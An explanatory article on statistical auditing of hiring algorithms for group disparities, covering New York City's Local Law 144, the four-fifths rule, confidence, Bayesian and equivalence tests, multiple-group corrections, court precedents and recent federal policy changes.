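Exam questions come with a short list of options, unlike most questions from patients. Questions about medical images are harder still. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tried to improve the stated confidence of two small models that answer multiple-choice questions about such images. On questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning, the models' confidence still could not separate right answers from wrong ones, so it would not help a hospital choose which answers a doctor should check.

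## Testing a hiring model's outputs for group differences

Many employers use software to score or screen job applicants. An auditor can check whether the software selects some groups less often than others, but part of any gap may be due to chance because the audit covers a limited number of applicants.

New York City has required such audits since July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers from screening people with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

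### What the city's audit reports

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates the ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity.

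The city's rule sets no minimum ratio and requires no confidence interval or statistical test, whereas the FDA's draft guidance recommends confidence intervals for subgroups of patients. The city's rule lets an employer use test data if it has too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, but doesn't define that phrase.

New York City's rule lets an auditor leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes this as consistent with federal guidelines. But a group's share of the data is a poor guide to how reliable its rate is. Among 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900, which is large enough to give a precise rate. One of the rule's examples has 168 applicants, including four Pacific Islander men, whom the auditor has to include because they make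 up 2.4% of the data. Three of the four score above the median, for a ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had scored below it, the ratio would have been 0.67.

### How the city has enforced the law

An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law, although applicants could use the figure in a lawsuit under other laws. Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or outweigh every other factor, and employers decide whether their tools qualify.

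New York City relied mainly on complaints to find violations of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a state audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When they phoned the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department.

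The department agreed to most of the state's recommendations. The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, but that warning covers its work in general.

### Why a fixed threshold makes two kinds of error

Auditors usually compare the impact ratio with 0.8. This threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, under which agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of discrimination.

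Suppose a model selects 19 of 50 applicants from one group (38%) and 250 of 500 from another (50%). The ratio of these rates is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. But if the two groups had the same true selection rate, meaning the rate among unlimited similar applicants, a gap at least this large would still occur about 10% of the time (a p-value of about 0.10).

Suppose the model selects 4,500 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 5,000 of 10,000 from the other. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the gap between the rates is about seven standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the model had selected the first group at the second group's rate, 500 more of its applicants would have advanced.

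The chance of a false alarm also depends on how selective the employer is. If the true selection rate is 50% for everyone, the observed rate in a group of 50 will fall below four-fifths of that about 6% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, this will happen about 25% of the time.

### A test for large groups

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace the fixed threshold with a test that takes group size into account. It needs only the model's decisions, so it works for a neural network or any other model. They use the statistical parity difference, which is the selection rate p in one group minus the rate q among everyone else. With n people in the group and m outside it, the standard error is

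SE = √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m)

The 95% confidence interval is p − q ± 1.96 × SE, and the test finds a disparity if the interval excludes zero. For 19 of 50 against 250 of 500, the difference is −12 percentage points and the standard error is 7.2, so the interval runs from −26 to +2 points. For the larger groups, the interval runs from −6.4 to −3.6 points.

To derive this result, the team divides applicants into four cells, according to whether they belong to the group and whether the model selected them. In large samples, the shares in the four cells approximately follow a joint bell curve, and so does a smooth function of them, such as a difference or ratio of rates. The same derivation therefore gives intervals for other fairness measures, such as the difference in selection rates among qualified applicants.

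The team compared the method with a fixed limit of 10 points on two public datasets, one of census incomes and one of criminal defendants (COMPAS). They split each dataset into training and test records in 20 ways. For one small group of defendants, they found a violation in about half of the splits using the fixed limit, but got the same result in every split using the new method. The team also mistakenly describes the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between selection rates. The rule applies to the ratio of the rates, which should be at least 0.8. Rates of 5% and 10% fail the rule because their ratio is 0.5, even though they differ by only 0.05.

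### A Bayesian test for small groups

The large-sample formula gives too narrow an interval when a group is small and the model makes the same prediction for everyone in it, as the Wald interval does for a network that finds every tumour. One group in the census data had only two people, and the model predicted a low income for both. The 95% interval ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for two people, and the bootstrap gave the same interval.

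If any of the four cells has fewer than 30 people, Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian test:

1. Count the people in each cell and add 1 to each count. This corresponds to a flat prior, which treats every combination of the four shares as equally likely before seeing the data.
2. Draw thousands of random sets of four shares from the Dirichlet distribution that these counts define.
3. Calculate the difference in selection rates for each draw.
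4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as a credible interval, and report a disparity if it excludes zero.

For the group of two, this interval ran from −19 to +49 points. The group with 19 of 50 selected also needs the Bayesian test, which gives about −25 to +3 points, close to the large-sample result. The exact cutoff of 30 hardly matters. On the census data, the tests found 1,159 disparities across all groups and splits with a cutoff of 1, and between 1,096 and 1,098 with every cutoff from 10 to 1,000.

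The flat prior can be misleading when selection is rare, because its average selection rate is 50%. Suppose an employer selects 1% of all applicants, and the model rejects the only applicant from one group. The credible interval for that group's selection rate starts at 1.3%, so the test would flag the group as having an unfair advantage. Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on the training data, which would be a better choice for a selective employer.

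### Groups too small to test

Some groups are so small that the test could not detect a disadvantage even if the model rejected every member. If it rejects all n members, the upper end of the 95% credible interval for the group's selection rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1))

The test can report a disadvantage only if the upper end of the interval for the group's selection rate is below the selection rate for everyone else. When the model rejects 90% of applicants, the rate for everyone else is 10%. The upper end is just above 10% with 34 people in the group and 9.7% with 35, so Ferrara and colleagues give 35 as the minimum. The same formula gives the other sizes in the table, assuming the comparison group is large.

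| Share of all applicants rejected | Smallest group in which the test can detect a disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 71 |
| 99% | 367 |

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls group sizes below the limit a "no-power zone". An auditor should report groups this small as untestable rather than as having no significant disparity.

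Groups just above the limit are still too small for an audit to reliably detect ordinary disparities. If a model selects 8% of one group and 10% of everyone else, the ratio of selection rates is 0.8. An audit would need about 1,700 people from the first group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### Why failing to find a difference is not evidence of fairness

The interval of −26 to +2 points is compatible with no disparity, but also with a very large one. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose issuing a "certificate of fairness" whenever their test fails to reject equal treatment. An employer could improve its chances of getting this certificate by testing few people, because disparities are harder to detect in small samples.

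An equivalence test avoids this by requiring evidence that any disparity is small. The auditor chooses a tolerance margin in advance, such as 10 percentage points either way, and the model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. For the groups of 10,000, the 90% interval is −6.2 to −3.8 points, so the model would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5.

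Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, apply the same idea to the ratio. They derive a confidence interval for it and a test that assumes the ratio is at or below the chosen limit unless the data show that it is higher. The table shows the results of both kinds of test, at the 5% level, for four invented audits.

| Selected in each group | Ratio | 95% interval | Significant difference | Shown to exceed 0.8 |
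|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 50, 250 of 500 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.04 | No | No |
| 25 of 50, 250 of 500 | 1.00 | 0.71 to 1.29 | No | No |
| 4,500 of 10,000, 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 | Yes | Yes |
| 3,500 of 10,000, 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.68 to 0.72 | Yes | No |

In the second audit, the selection rates are identical, but 50 people are too few to show that the true ratio exceeds 0.8, while about 80 would be enough. Besse and colleagues give a real example from German credit records, where the ratio between applicants of different origins was 0.77. Its interval of 0.68 to 0.87 includes 0.8, so those records can't establish whether the true ratio meets the four-fifths rule.

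The third audit finds a real difference, but it is within the margin. The law or the employer, not a statistical test, determines whether a ratio of 0.90 is acceptable. The most useful report gives the interval so that readers can apply their own margin.

### Testing many groups at once

Testing more groups raises the chance of a false alarm. In an audit of 14 groups, if the tests were independent and no group's true rate differed, testing each at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 51% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues' procedure tests each group at the same level and does not correct for this.

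The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups, so each of the 14 tests needs a p-value of 0.0036 or less. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but it misses many real disparities. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which SAFER used to select treatment recommendations, instead limits the average share of false alarms among the groups it flags. If the three smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.006 and 0.010, and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni flags only the first group, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags all three.

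In 2024 Cherian and Candès described a way to calculate an interval for each group so that all the intervals are correct simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They use the bootstrap to estimate how large the biggest error across all the groups is likely to be, and widen every interval accordingly. For 14 independent groups, the multiplier in the large-sample formula would rise from 1.96 to about 2.9. The bootstrap also accounts for overlapping groups, such as women and women under 30, which need less widening because their errors tend to be similar. The method can cover infinitely many groups, such as every possible age range. An auditor can therefore choose which group to report after seeing the results without invalidating its interval.

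Tang and colleagues avoid resampling with a method called empirical likelihood. It gives each person in the data a weight and asks how far the weights must move from equality to make the disparity vanish. For the group with 19 of 50 selected, and a target rate of 50%, each selected person has to count as 1.32 people and each rejected person as 0.81. The test statistic is

−2 Σ log(wᵢ)

where wᵢ is person i's weight. Here it is 2.9. If there were no true disparity, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test does not reject equal treatment. With several groups, one set of weights must remove all the disparities together, and the cutoff is higher.

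In simulations, the coverage of this method's intervals was closer to the stated level than that of bootstrap intervals, and the method ran several orders of magnitude faster. To flag individual groups, Tang and colleagues combine it with a tolerance margin and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. On the COMPAS data, the method flagged a higher rate of positive predictions for African-American men under 25. The theory assumes large samples. The calculation also has no solution if the model rejected everyone in a group, because no weighting of rejected people produces a selection rate above zero. Very small groups therefore still need something like the Bayesian test.

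### Why the largest gap is usually too large

The impact ratio compares each group with the group that has the highest observed rate. That group probably came out highest partly by luck, as the best-looking sepsis dose in the hospital records did, so its rate is probably too high and the lowest group's rate too low. The reported gap therefore tends to exaggerate the true one, especially when groups are small.

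The city's example divides 168 applicants into 14 groups of 4 to 20 members. Scoring rates range from 25% to 75%, for an impact ratio of 0.33. If every applicant had an even chance of scoring above the median, at least one group would reach 75% and another would fall to 25% or lower about 65% of the time. A fair tool would therefore usually produce a ratio that looks like severe discrimination.

Lum and colleagues showed in 2022 that common summaries of differences between groups, including the largest gap and the variance across groups, all have this upward bias. For the variance, the reason is simple. On average,

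observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Suppose ten groups have 25 members each and selection rates near 50%. Sampling alone gives their observed rates a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 12 points, subtracting the sampling variance leaves an estimated true variance of 144 − 100 = 44, or a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Lum and colleagues developed a correction of this kind, with an uncertainty interval. On one real dataset, differences between groups that had seemed statistically significant were no longer significant after the correction.

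The bias also makes comparisons between audits unfair. An audit that divides people into many small groups will usually report a larger maximum gap than one that divides the same people by sex alone, even if the model treats everyone equally.

### Applicants whose result depends on the training run

All these intervals describe one fixed model. Even with unlimited applicants, they would not show whether a model retrained in the same way would make the same decisions. Suppose a model selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The vendor retrains it, and the new version also selects 500 of each, but 150 men and 150 women who passed before now fail, and 150 other men and 150 other women now pass. The ratio is 1.00 in both audits, even though 600 of the 2,000 applicants get a different result depending on which version the employer uses.

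Cooper and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 by training many models on bootstrap samples of the same data. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If 90 of 100 models select an applicant, two randomly chosen models agree 82% of the time. If only 50 select the applicant, two models agree about half the time, and the decision is close to a coin toss. In the team's examples from the COMPAS data, the models all agreed about one defendant and were almost evenly split on another. Dusenberry and colleagues found the same kind of instability in predicted risks of death.

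The team proposed an ensemble that abstains when its members disagree too much. After accounting for arbitrary decisions this way, they found little difference in error rates between groups on most of the standard fairness datasets, even without any method designed to make the models fairer. An employer could pass the applications on which the ensemble abstains to a recruiter. But recruiters can be inconsistent or biased too, so an audit should cover their decisions as well as the model's.

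### Statistical significance and practical size in court

Under the Uniform Guidelines, a gap too small to violate the four-fifths rule can still count as discrimination if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A gap that violates the rule may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. In 1977 the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation.

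Courts have disagreed about whether a statistically significant gap must also be large. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the federal appeals court for New York considered a police promotion exam that 50 of 64 Black candidates and 455 of 508 white candidates had passed. The ratio of pass rates was 0.87, and the gap was 2.68 standard errors. The court found the evidence insufficient, partly because the gap would have lost its significance if two more Black candidates had passed. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), another appeals court considered a drug test that about 1.3% of Black police officers and 0.3% of white officers had failed. The ratio of pass rates was 0.99, but the court held that statistical significance was enough for the officers' initial case and refused to require a large effect.

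Such a gap does not decide a legal case, because an employer can defend a practice that is necessary for the job. Similarly, according to Ferrara's 2026 thesis, auditors cannot tell from selection rates alone whether a gap reflects bias or a relevant qualification. One method in the thesis removes whatever the job-related features explain and tests whether the ranking still depends on group membership. The test is reliable only if the features are well chosen, since a "job-related" feature such as years of experience may itself reflect past discrimination.

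Removing sex or race from a model's inputs does not guarantee similar outputs across groups. Besse and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict who has a high income, and it predicted high incomes for women 0.25 times as often as for men. Without sex as an input, the ratio was 0.27, a change well within the margin of error.

The federal government has moved away from judging employers by group outcomes. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact, or discrimination that can be shown without proof of intent, into employment law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September.

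In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026), the department would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under that standard, even a gap of seven standard errors would not be enough by itself to establish liability. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the ones that contain the four-fifths rule.

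Neither the order nor the opinion repeals the 1991 statute or binds the courts, so applicants can still sue. New York City's audit requirement also remains in force, but its racial and ethnic categories come from the workforce reports that employers file with the EEOC. The commission voted on 21 July 2026 to propose ending those reports (Morrissette, 2026, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*). If the commission ends them, the city may have to define the categories itself.
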